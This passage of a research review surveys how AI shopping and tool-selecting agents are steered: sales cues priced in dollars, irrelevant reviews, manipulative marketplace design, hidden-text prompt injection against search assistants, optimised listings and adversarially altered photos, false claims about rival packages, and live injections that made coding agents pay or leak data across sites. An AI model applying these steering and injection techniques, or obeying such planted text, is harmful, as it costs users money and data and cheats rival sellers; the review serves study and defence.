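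### What a cue is worth in money

Selection rates have a ceiling. If two sales claims both win every trial, the rates can't show which is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, get round this by making the product with the claim more expensive until the agent picks it only half the time. They call that premium the cue's price-equivalent:

$$PE = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}$$

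$S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the agent picks the product with the cue when that product costs a fraction $g$ more than its rival. The two products have the same rating, number of ratings and specifications. Each product has the cue equally often, and the product with the cue is listed first as often as second, so neither the product nor its position can explain the result.

GPT-4o chose between two pairs of headphones, one with an added claim that it was the best-selling model and that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. When both pairs cost $130, GPT-4o picked the one with the claim in all 144 trials. It still picked that pair more than half the time at a 12% premium ($145.60), but less than half the time at 18% ($153.40). A straight line between those two results crosses 50% at a premium of 12.9%, so the claim offset a price difference of about $17. A user who sent this agent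 shopping could pay up to that much extra for headphones with no other advantage.

The table gives other results for GPT-4o on headphones, with the percentages converted for a $130 pair.

| Sentence added to the description | Price-equivalent | On $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | $2 |
| Only a few are left in stock | 1.6% | $2 |
| A neutral fact | 2.0% | $3 |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | $17 |
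| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | $26 |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | $28 |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (rival: one in ten returns it) | 22.3% | $29 |

Ranking these effects by selection rate alone would have put some in the wrong order. At equal prices, the agent picked the product with the stock warning 95% of the time and the one described as kept by nine in ten buyers only 72% of the time, but a small price difference cancelled the effect of the stock warning. The last row is the clearest sign of a flaw, because both descriptions state the same return rate and the agent still gave up as much as $29 for the preferred wording.

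GPT-4o did give more weight to relevant expertise. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from experts in the right field was worth 21.6%.

Other models had quite different weaknesses. The claim of 10,000 customers was equivalent to a 13.4% price difference for Llama-3.3-70B but only 1.8% for a Claude Sonnet model. The Claude model also avoided the product with the stock warning in about four out of five trials. A low figure can mean that a cue is weak or that the agent is highly sensitive to price. Amazon's Nova Micro bought the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time at a 10% premium, so its very high figures mostly reflect insensitivity to price.

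The $17 figure is a rough estimate for a 2024 model. Rewording the request changed some price-equivalents by up to eight percentage points, and the separate results for the six pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%. The ranking of weak and strong claims varied less than the exact amounts.

### Reviews that should not matter

A shopper might reasonably take popularity as a sign of quality. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) removes that reason by using tasks with one right answer, the cheapest product that meets every listed requirement. The model receives all the prices and specifications it needs. The wrong product is cheaper but fails a requirement in 12 of the 24 tasks, and meets every requirement but costs more in the other 12.

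Researchers compared the products that five open models chose with and without first reading reviews of something the user hadn't asked about, such as the packaging. Reviews that criticized the right product or praised the wrong one more than doubled the probability that a model would choose the wrong one. This probability rose by 13.5 percentage points when the wrong product failed a requirement and by 8.1 points when it only cost more, so the reviews could outweigh even a condition the user had set.

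The next table gives the change in the probability of choosing the wrong product, in percentage points.

| Product in the reviews | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Right product | +0.15 | +2.40 |
| Wrong product | +19.24 | +17.10 |

The average of the bottom row is 16.89 points higher than that of the top row, which is the effect of reviewing the wrong product instead of the right one. Replacing criticism with praise raised the preference for the reviewed product by only 2.19 points, the average difference between the columns. Whether a product was mentioned mattered far more than whether the comment was favorable, and a complaint about the wrong product's packaging helped it almost as much as a compliment.

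These figures are the probabilities a model assigned to two answers right after reading a short passage. An agent that browses a whole shop sees reviews of many products, which might dilute the effect. Zheng and colleagues tested closed models only on workplace decisions between a more and a less cautious option, where accounts of past failures or successes moved Claude Opus 4.7 by about 40 points in either direction. These decisions had no correct answer, so the results show that the accounts influenced the models, but not that they caused errors.

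### A shop that steers with true information

A platform can influence an agent without adding any content about a product. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine mock marketplaces, including a general shop, a food delivery service and a site for short stays. Each task has exactly one best product, which meets all the user's requirements and beats every other qualifying product on the user's stated preferences. The agent attempts each task in a neutral version of the marketplace and in one that favours other products.

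The second version uses eight common commercial practices:

- sponsored placement
- search rankings that bury some products
- drip pricing, which reveals part of the cost late
- discounts and reference prices
- add-ons selected in advance
- messages about urgency or popularity
- badges and reviews that build trust
- extra effort for some choices

Both versions list the same products, prices and specifications, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it pays. The marketplace changes only the order, prominence and timing of true information.

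Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other. Even the most robust model, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested each practice separately on GPT-5.6 Sol in the general shop, where it had found the best product every time without steering. Sponsored placement lowered its success rate to 63.3%, preferential ranking to 75.0% and drip pricing to 83.3%. Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" tag makes agents less likely to choose a product, but they held the product's position fixed. Sponsored placement also moves the product to a better position, which helps it much more than the tag hurts it.

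Greater visibility explains only part of that gain. When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, the agent opened its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none.

Agents also stopped looking too soon. In a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of neutral runs. With steering, it stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. Agents were similarly hasty when faced with drip pricing. When it was the only practice switched on, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the product with the incomplete price in 35 of 60 runs.

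The user's wording can also bias the agent's choice. When a request listed two preferences without ranking them, such as low weight and long battery life, the agent treated the first as more important. Among the products it had inspected, it bought the one that was best on the preference listed first in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when the researchers reversed the order.

CAVEAT is a stress test, so the 17.3% figure is not an estimate of what users lose on real sites. It switches on all eight practices at once and never lets the platform favour the best product, as a real shop sometimes will. As Wadi and Ma's results would suggest, more reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which bought the best product in the steered version of the general shop in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. But the failure in the larger shop also came at high effort, so extra reasoning may protect users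 only when the best product is fairly easy to find.

### Where marketing ends and an attack begins

The marketplaces in CAVEAT contain no false information, but their users usually end up with a worse product. Li and colleagues distinguish this from an attack, in which someone deliberately tries to compromise the agent. They see a platform that favours profitable products as working as designed. Cherep and colleagues likewise describe their nudges as attempts to influence an agent rather than attack it.

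There is a good case for treating all this as persuasion, since sellers have always written for whoever does the buying. A best-seller claim gives the buyer some information, and an agent with a vague request has to choose on some basis. Buecheler and colleagues stress that a high price-equivalent doesn't prove that the agent is irrational, since the cue may carry real information. They treat truthfulness as the limit on acceptable cues and use only plausible sentences that they stipulate to be true. A platform could enforce such a rule by checking sales figures against its records, but it couldn't enforce a rule about sellers' motives, which it can't observe.

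The opposing view is that the agent's job is to apply the user's criteria, so anything that sways it without bearing on those criteria exploits a defect. Buecheler and colleagues note that an earlier study, *Bias Beware*, treats such cues as black-box attacks on recommender systems. The irrelevant reviews and the $29 effect of rewording a return rate both fit this description.

Empty praise can also sway an agent's choice. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models from 2026 choose between software tools listed in a directory. Adding phrases such as "world-class" to a tool's description raised its selection rate by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a checkable specification did. When the praised tool's capacity was too small for the job, GPT-5.4 nano still picked it in 51% of trials, up from 16% without the praise. But praise never led either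 model to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

Zheng and colleagues argue that irrelevant reviews also pose a security risk. Developers train models to reject instructions that conflict with the user's, but an irrelevant review contains no instructions, so an attacker could steer an agent with text that looks like any other published content. The risk is greater because a quirk in a popular model affects everyone who shops with it, whereas a salesman's trick works on only some customers.

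A standard that only requires sellers' claims to be true is too lenient. Li and colleagues point out that regulators already restrict drip pricing and some reference prices because true statements can mislead. But calling every use of an agent's defect an attack is too strict, since any seller whose product happened to be at the top left of the page would count as an attacker.

A more useful test may be whether the user would have got a better deal, by their own stated criteria, without the change. By this test, a best-seller claim does no harm if it breaks a tie between equally good headphones at the same price. It does harm if the user pays $17 more because of it, and so does a review that leads the agent to a product the user had ruled out. The test can't be applied when someone just asks for "a good speaker", as many people do.

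Intent doesn't settle such cases either, because an honest seller and a manipulator can publish the same true sentence. The only difference may be that the manipulator tried hundreds of versions on the agent's model and kept the one that worked best. Retailers have long tested advertisements on people in much the same way.

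## Listings optimised to be chosen

A seller can write a listing for an agent, watch what the agent picks, and revise the listing until the agent chooses its product, rather than just hoping that the agent's biases favour it. Researchers first studied such attacks on AI search engines and later on shopping agents like the one buying the speaker.

### Winning a recommendation

Nestaas and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments on two working products, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which search the web and have a language model write the answer. They put up 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, then asked for a recommendation. Some pages contained text meant to sway the model, often in tiny white letters that a visitor wouldn't see.

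In one test, Bing compared two similar invented cameras. Without an attack, it recommended both every time. When the first camera's page contained the hidden text, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Bing had already been recommending the first camera every time, the difference came entirely from recommending the second one less often.

The hidden text could also make up for a product's lack of reputation. When invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented ones 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

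The researchers also tested plugins, which are external tools that a model chooses based on descriptions written by their providers. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had to choose a news plugin. Some manipulated descriptions raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Ordinary praise had no effect on these models, but serious accusations against rival plugins did.

Most of the search-engine attacks used prompt injection to win a choice that the user had delegated. Nestaas and colleagues argue that exaggerated claims about plugins can work without any explicit instruction. However, their published example follows its accusations with an instruction to use a particular plugin, which weakens their evidence that persuasion alone works.

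The text can also work from a site other than the seller's own. In a test with an invented newspaper, text on an unrelated site made Bing cite only that newspaper in up to 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% for attacks on a product's own page. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that carried the text, so a seller could plausibly deny involvement.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers told the search engines to look on their test site, which ranked too low to appear otherwise. They partly addressed this by adding a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which ordinary searches did find. Bing and Perplexity both repeated the page's claim to be the most reliable source about the laboratory. But far fewer pages compete for a laboratory's name than for the word "camera", so the test provides little evidence of how often a seller's page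 would reach the model.

### When every seller attacks

If one seller gains from an attack, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues asked for a recommendation from four products and varied how many of the sellers attacked. Let $r_A(k)$ be the recommendation rate of a seller that attacks while $k$ of its three rivals also attack, and $r_N(k)$ the rate of one that doesn't. They found the pattern

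$$r_A(k) > r_N(k) \text{ for every } k, \qquad r_A(3) < r_N(0)$$

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but when all four attack, they all do worse than if none had. This is partly because Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

The dilemma is different when an agent has to buy exactly one speaker. The eight selection rates then always add up to 100%, so the sellers as a group can't lose sales. If all eight attack equally well, their selection rates end up roughly where they started and their effort is wasted. The buyer stands to lose, and so does the seller with the best product, which no longer stands out.

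In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a market of this kind with models from 2026. Ten real data tools competed to answer 360 questions about Amazon products, and ten others did the same for Instagram accounts. The researchers ran every tool in advance, so they knew which ones could answer each question. A buyer agent had to choose a tool from the descriptions alone. Each tool had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description 19 times and was instructed to get the tool selected more often. The instruction mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration.

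The table shows how often buyer agents picked the most capable tool, averaged over Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The rates after the rewrites are averages over the last five rounds.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The tools' real vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
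| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

Results differed widely between the buyers, which the averages don't show. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the best tool won 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

All five seller models claimed more and more features, including some that their tools usually failed to deliver. With four of the models, this did buyers little harm, because the best tool lost customers mainly to other capable tools. In 11 of the 16 markets with these sellers, buyers answered more questions at the end than at the start, since a longer list of mostly true features helped them match tools to questions.

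Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception. Its seller agents claimed features that were missing from the sample output they had seen, and they copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions sounded alike. Buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. On Amazon, the share of questions they could answer fell from about 89% to 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. Buyers had never chosen the tools that could answer almost nothing when they saw the vendors' descriptions, but now chose them a quarter to two fifths of the time.

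In a shorter rerun on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked for accurate claims reduced the exaggeration to a mild level, even with Gemini. Competition therefore doesn't have to ruin a market if agents write reasonably honest listings. The buyers in this test also had less information than a shopping agent does, because they saw no prices, reviews or sellers' names.

### Superlatives and advertising copy

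The simplest way to optimise a listing is to call the product the best. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on tools that models access through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Each manipulated tool competed with five others that did the same job, so a model choosing at random would pick it 16.7% of the time. The tests covered eight kinds of tool, with ten requests for each, and five models from 2024 and 2025: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o.

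A tool with a sweeping superlative in its description was chosen in every trial in almost all settings. A superlative in the name usually had the same effect, although GPT-4o sometimes chose the tool less often than chance would predict. In the earlier plugin test, by contrast, praise had no effect. The results probably differ because the tests used different models and because the news plugins offered different sources, whereas these six tools were interchangeable. Cherep and colleagues likewise found that nudges matter most when two products are otherwise equal.

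A reviewer would easily notice such superlatives, so the researchers also tried a subtler method. GPT-4o rewrote each description in one of four advertising styles, such as expert endorsement or emotional appeal. It then repeatedly altered and combined the drafts, keeping those that looked least suspicious. The finished descriptions won 92% of trials with Gemini, 79% with DeepSeek, 74% with Qwen3, 63% with Claude and 22% with GPT-4o. Expert endorsement worked best overall, winning at least 95% of trials with every model except GPT-4o.

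These averages are less precise than they look. In 23 of the 32 combinations of tool and style, GPT-4o chose the manipulated tool either every time or never, so ten similar requests about the same six descriptions are closer to one trial than to ten. The researchers also assumed the 16.7% baseline instead of measuring how often a model picked each tool before the edit. That hardly matters when a superlative gets the tool chosen every time, but it means GPT-4o's 22% could easily be chance.

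Praise may also become less effective once everyone uses it. In a final test, six of eight tools for telling the time used one of these methods and two kept honest descriptions. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini picked an honest tool every time, and their responses cited a preference for the most straightforward one. GPT-4o and Qwen3 always picked a manipulated one. In the 2024 plugin test, Claude 3 Opus had behaved much like the first group. It normally chose a plugin that gathered news from several sources. A single attacker could change its choice, but when several attacked, it went back to that plugin or chose none. This behaviour would limit the arms race between sellers, but the 2025 test covered only one kind of tool.

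### How Cross-Modal Preference Steering works

In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues introduced Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS), which edits a listing's text and photo together. The attacker sells one of the eight items on the page and can change only that item's description and photo. The new description must mean roughly the same as the old one and contain no false information. No colour value in the photo may change by more than 8/255.

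In a slightly shortened form, the seller tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta,\,T}\; P\big[f(I_0+\delta,\,T)=t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255},\;\; T \in N(T_0)$$

The seller looks for the change $\delta$ to the original photo $I_0$ and the rewording of the original description $T_0$ that make the agent $f$ most likely to choose the seller's item $t$. The rewording must come from $N(T_0)$, the set of acceptable rewordings.

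The seller can't calculate that probability without access to the model, but it can watch what the agent does. CPS therefore works by trial and error:

1. GPT-4.1, working for the attacker, reads the current description and the agent's last response. It makes small edits to the text and names two concepts for the photo, a favourable one to move towards and an unfavourable one to move away from.
2. Software adjusts the photo by projected gradient descent, using public CLIP models in place of the agent's own image encoder.
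3. The agent sees the page with the new text and photo and makes its choice. GPT-4.1 receives the response, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving or the attempts run out.

The second step works much like Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack, which used four models, but Jiang and colleagues drew 12 at random from a pool of 19 at each iteration. They also averaged over random crops of the photo so that the effect would survive resizing.

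The researchers tested candidate concepts on an open model, where they could read the probability of each choice. General praise for an item as the best of its kind worked better than descriptions that fitted the particular picture.

### How often agents chose the edited item

The researchers tested CPS on shopping pages and on pages of film posters, with 100 pages for each combination of model and method. They picked the target item at random, so the chance rate is about 12.5%. The table gives selection rates in percent for models from 2024 and 2025. The "superlative" columns show the results of MPMA's description attack on the same tasks.

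| Model | Shopping, superlative | Shopping, CPS text only | Shopping, CPS text and photo | Films, superlative | Films, CPS text only | Films, CPS text and photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 67 | 71 | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57 | 61 | 62 | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28 | 33 | 41 | 23 | 26 | 32 |
| Pixtral Large | 17 | 17 | 21 | 19 | 38 | 40 |

GPT-4.1 chose the edited product more than five times as often as chance (12.5%) would predict, too large a difference to be luck. Pixtral's 21% in shopping is only just distinguishable from chance, and its 17% for text alone can't be distinguished from it.

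Jiang and colleagues conclude that editing both text and photo is significantly more effective than editing one of them. For GPT-4.1, their data don't establish this. With 100 trials, a rate of about 70% has a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

or nine percentage points either way. The margin on the difference between two such rates is about 13 points. In shopping, the combined attack beat text alone by four points and MPMA's one-line superlative by one. With films, adding the photo made no difference at all.

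Across the whole table, the combined attack shows some sign of a small gain over text alone. It did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The average gain was 3.5 points, but the margin of error is nearly five points even with all 800 trials for each method. CPS has a clearer advantage over the superlative in being much harder to spot.

The methods being compared are also allowed to change different things. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's Last Choice* that scores for listing optimisers aren't comparable when one method is allowed to change more than another, because a higher score can reflect greater freedom rather than a better method. MPMA is allowed to add unsupported claims, while CPS must preserve the description's meaning but is allowed to alter the photo. Equal scores under these rules suggest that CPS's rewording is quite effective, since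 it had less freedom with the text.

The experiment may have raised CPS's rates by using GPT-4.1 to write the edits, since GPT-4.1 was also the model they influenced most often. It may be unusually good at writing text that sways its own choices, in which case a seller using it against another company's model would do worse.

The other caveat is that CPS tries out its edits on the agent, and the paper doesn't state whether the agent made its final choice on a new page with different competitors. If the procedure stopped at the first success and counted it, some of the wins would be luck. An agent that picked at random would choose the target at least once in ten tries with probability $1 - 0.875^{10}$, or 74%. There is no evidence that the researchers counted this way, and the superlative scored 70% without such trials, so wording clearly does sway GPT-4.1. But a test on new pages would show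 whether a finished listing keeps its advantage when the shop adds a competitor or changes the order.

### What the photo adds

Jiang and colleagues also tested changing only the photo. They assumed that many shoppers ask for the same feature, such as a marble table or a particular brand of shoe, and altered the picture to suggest it. GPT-4.1's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 6.5% to 25.3%. Wu and colleagues' older CLIP attack raised GPT-4.1's rate by about one percentage point and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged.

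The paper doesn't give the number of trials for this test, but all the test's rates are consistent with 170. If that is right, the margin of error on GPT-4.1's seven-point rise is nearly eight points, so the rise might be due to chance. Qwen's 19-point rise is well outside the margin. However, the researchers had searched for persuasive concepts using an open model that was either the same Qwen model or a smaller version of it (the paper gives both). This may help explain why altered photos worked best on Qwen in the main test too.

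The photo attack worked much better when the researchers only asked models to describe a picture. It made GPT-4.1 misidentify what was pictured in 62.5% of cases on average, from 95% for swapping cats and dogs to 45% for bicycles and motorcycles. On a shop page, the photo is small and has accurate text next to it, which also weakened Wu and colleagues' attack.

The CLIP test by Seip and Hein suggested that a photo may mislead a model more easily about what a product is than about how good it is. Results in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) fit this. Researchers altered the photo of a cheap watch so that its vector matched that of a $10,000 Rolex. Every model they tested had preferred a better watch before the change and recommended the cheap one after it. They also tried this on browser agents, disguising a watch-shaped sweet as an Apple Watch. A seller who does this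 misleads the agent about what the product is, so the user may get something quite different from what they asked for.

### What the seller has to know

CPS needs less access than most of the image attacks, and a seller can often guess users' requests. The attack works only when several items fit the request, as with "a Bluetooth speaker".

Testing edits on the agent that will do the shopping is harder. A seller could open an account with the same shopping assistant and send it to the shop, but would have to publish a new description or photo for each trial and wait for the shop to show it. The seller would also have to know which assistant its customers use. Jiang and colleagues tested each listing on the model it was tuned for, and they don't report how a listing tuned for GPT-4.1 does with Qwen or Pixtral. That result would matter more than the 71% in a real shop, where customers use different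 agents.

A seller who can't test edits could still use a superlative or ask a model for persuasive copy. MPMA's methods did not query the target model, and on GPT-4.1 the superlative worked about as well as CPS. Testing edits may therefore help less than the design of CPS suggests, at least where the shop allows obvious boasting.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated CPS on models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests of wording alone, in markets for software.

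Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions that people download to extend what an agent can do. They copied 100 real skills and added one sentence to each copy that exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. When agents chose between the original and the copy, they picked the copy in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with 50% by chance. All four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B) favoured the copy.

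The two skills did the same thing, so the choice alone did not harm the user. The researchers didn't test copies with a neutral extra sentence, so some of the effect may come from the added length. They also studied how an attacker gets a skill shown to the agent, which Nestaas and colleagues had left out. Adding about 20 tokens chosen by an automatic search gave a skill a higher relevance score than the original in 86% of comparisons. When the ranking also counted downloads, as a real skill registry does, the altered skill still ranked above the baseline in 74%.

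Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied attacks on a rival, the other half of the 2024 work. They asked agents to install one of two software packages. The description of one package contained a single false statement about the other, for example that its developers had abandoned it, but no instruction to the agent. In one example, the agent rejected the slandered package even though its version was 14 months newer and it had 69 times as many weekly downloads.

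The results varied widely between recent models. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package in 72 trials, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. In a separate test, 13 models named the package they would install, and chose the attacker's in 50.7% of decisions. The rates ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model, but newer and larger models weren't consistently safer.

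Whether a false claim sways a shopping agent seems to depend on whether the agent can check it. Louck and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, choose between Amazon products by star rating, which each listing displayed. False statements about the rival product changed its choice in only 3% to 7% of pairs. They then gave the same model shopping tasks from an earlier study, where the text claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued. Nothing in a listing could confirm or refute that claim, and the model switched to the attacker's product in 39 of 75 cases.

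## Goals and access compared

The same shop page can contain both a listing reworded to win sales and a review written to hijack accounts. The table compares the four kinds of attack described so far.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Does the user's task still get done? | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | An action outside the task, such as a payment or a data leak; sometimes a sale | A post, review or message; usually the site's code if the text is to be hidden | Roughly what the user will ask for, since generic wording works less often | Often, because the agent may treat the extra action as a step in the task | The user, or rival sellers if the aim is a sale |
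| Pop-ups | A click that starts a download, opens a false sign-in form or grants a permission | The page or an advertising slot | The user's request in the 2024 attacks; only a plausible excuse in later ones | Sometimes, if the agent carries on after the click | The user |
| Altered images | An action outside the task, or a sale | One photo, advert or wallpaper | Usually the parameters of the agent's model or a close relative | Yes if the aim is a sale; often not in a takeover | Rival sellers if the aim is a sale; the user in a takeover |
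| Optimised listings | A sale or a recommendation | The seller's own text and photos | What shoppers are likely to ask for; sometimes how the agent responds to trial edits | Yes | Rival sellers, and the user if the product is worse or costs more |

### A thousand speaker purchases

Suppose 1,000 people each send an agent to buy a Bluetooth speaker from the page with eight suitable listings, and each sale earns the seller an assumed $10. By chance, a listing would get 125 sales. Suppose one seller uses Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS) and reaches the 71% selection rate that Jiang and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Its listing then gets 710 sales. The seller's extra profit, in dollars, is

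$$1000 \times (0.71 - 0.125) \times 10 = 5850$$

All of this comes from the other seven sellers, whose combined sales fall from 875 to 290, or from 125 each to about 41. If the speakers are equally good and cost the same, the 585 shoppers whose purchases changed lose nothing. If the favoured speaker costs $2 more, they pay an extra $1,170 in total. They can't tell that they were affected, because 125 of the 710 buyers would have got that speaker anyway.

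If someone plants instructions in a review on the same page and they work on only 1% of the agents, there are ten victims. If the attacker takes $585 from each, the total is the same $5,850, but each victim loses almost 300 times as much as a shopper who overpaid by $2.

The figure of 710 sales assumes that every purchase goes through an agent running on GPT-4.1. If purchases were split equally among the four models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the average selection rate would be 49% and the seller would make about 488 sales. Even that estimate assumes the seller could show each model a listing tuned for it, or find one listing that works equally well on all four.

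The calculation also assumes that the shop leaves the edited listing up and that no rival optimises its own listing. If a rival did, much of the gain would be cancelled. The starting point of 125 sales is right for a speaker picked at random, but a popular one might already sell 300, so its sales would have less room to grow.

The 71% comes from 100 test rounds with randomly chosen targets, so it describes a group of sellers better than any one of them. One listing might be chosen almost every time and another hardly ever. Sampling error alone means the average could be anywhere from about 620 to 800 sales.

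### Small thefts and expensive recommendations

In this example, takeover causes large losses for a few people, while steering causes small losses for many. That is the usual pattern, but the size of the loss depends on what the agent can do and how far the user relies on it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns that don't fit the pattern. Zscaler found both on live websites in 2026.

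One site posed as documentation for a Python library. Its operator had filled the page with search keywords so that coding agents would find it when they looked for help. Off-screen text and a block of structured data meant for search engines presented a $3 licence fee as the way to fix an error. The page took payment by card or cryptocurrency and issued a made-up licence key. The same attacker had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites.

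Zscaler tested the page on its own coding agent, which had payment tools and no spending limit. Of the 26 models it tried, four paid: Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025.

This takeover costs each victim about as much as a bad purchase. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler research director suggested that the attacker may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The attacker would need 1,950 payments of $3 to match the seller's $5,850, and there is no sign that the scheme has earned nearly that much. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. Zscaler's report doesn't show whether anyone paid by card.

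The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI models to treat it as the official one and rank it first. This prompt injection has a steering goal, since the user asks the agent to find the right site and the attacker influences which one it picks. But a user who gives a fake financial site access to their savings could lose far more than $2.

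None of the 26 models accepted the imitation when they had the real DeBank site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent shopping for a speaker always has rival listings to compare, but an agent looking for one particular company may not see the genuine site.

### Why success rates aren't comparable

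GPT-4.1 chose the item promoted with CPS in 71% of purchases, while the highest rate of completed attacks in WASP, the 2025 test on copies of Reddit and GitLab, was 17%. This difference does not mean that steering works four times as well as takeover.

One reason is that the two rates start from different baselines, close to zero for most takeovers and 12.5% for a choice among eight speakers. If $p_0$ is the selection rate before the attack and $p_1$ the rate after it, the share of otherwise lost purchases that the seller now wins is

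$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} = \frac{0.71 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} \approx 0.67$$

Correcting for the baseline can change how results rank, even among steering attacks. When agents chose between an original software skill and a copy with one promotional sentence added, they picked the copy 77.6% of the time. That is higher than 71%, but the baseline was 50%, so the sentence shifted only 55% of the choices that would otherwise have gone to the original.

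Studies also define success differently. Takeover studies have counted clicks, diversions and completed attacks, and these measures can differ several-fold for the same agent. Zscaler's figure of four in 26 is a share of models, so it doesn't measure how often any one model would pay. In preference manipulation, the seller only wants the agent to select its product, so a selection is a complete success.

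The tests also remove different obstacles that an attacker would face in real use. Many takeover experiments start the agent near the planted text and already logged in, while the CPS tests used only pages full of suitable items. In real use, the planted text may never reach an agent that is logged in to anything valuable, and a listing may be on the fourth page of results, where the agent may not see it.

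Repeated visits help an attacker seeking takeover more than a seller manipulating preferences. If an attack works on 1% of visits and the visits are independent, a user whose agent makes 100 such visits has a 63% chance of at least one takeover, and one may be enough to lose the account. A seller whose product is selected 71% of the time makes about 71 sales from 100 purchases, and the agent has to select the product again for each new sale.

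Comparing the two dangers fairly requires multiplying, for each, the chance that an agent encounters the attacker's content, the chance that the content works, and the loss when it does. Most experiments measure only the chance that the content works.

### Whether steering needs less access

Jiang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on web agents needed control of a legitimate site's code, write access to the agent's memory, the model's parameters or, for pop-ups, advance knowledge of the user's request. A seller trying to manipulate an agent's preferences only has to edit its own listing.

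The contrast is weaker than it looks. The list leaves out instructions planted in ordinary posts, which WASP had already tested using only the access any commenter has. CPS also assumes that the attacker knows what users ask for, the same assumption Jiang and colleagues treat as a drawback of pop-ups. Both kinds of attack work better when attackers can practice on the agent first, so the need for feedback doesn't distinguish them.

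### Leaks from one site to another

An injection can also do harm beyond the site that carries it. Browsers' same-origin policy stops a script on one page from reading data on another unless both pages have the same protocol (such as http or https), host name and port number. But an agent that reads one page and types into another can carry data between them without breaking any rule the browser enforces.

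In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsing products in January and February 2026. In ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, the agent could type into pages and read a frame (a page embedded inside another page) from a different site. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did neither. The researchers conclude that in the less restricted products, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

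In a demonstration in Atlas, a user asked for a summary of a page, and the agent included content from an embedded frame. Instructions on the page then led the agent to type the summary into a form that automatically sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking data from the page around it.

The reverse version matters more for access. Sites with private data usually prevent outsiders from embedding their pages, but they often embed adverts. An advertiser whose frame contained an effective injection could therefore collect information from the page around it, in some cases including what the user had typed. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the browser displayed as dots.

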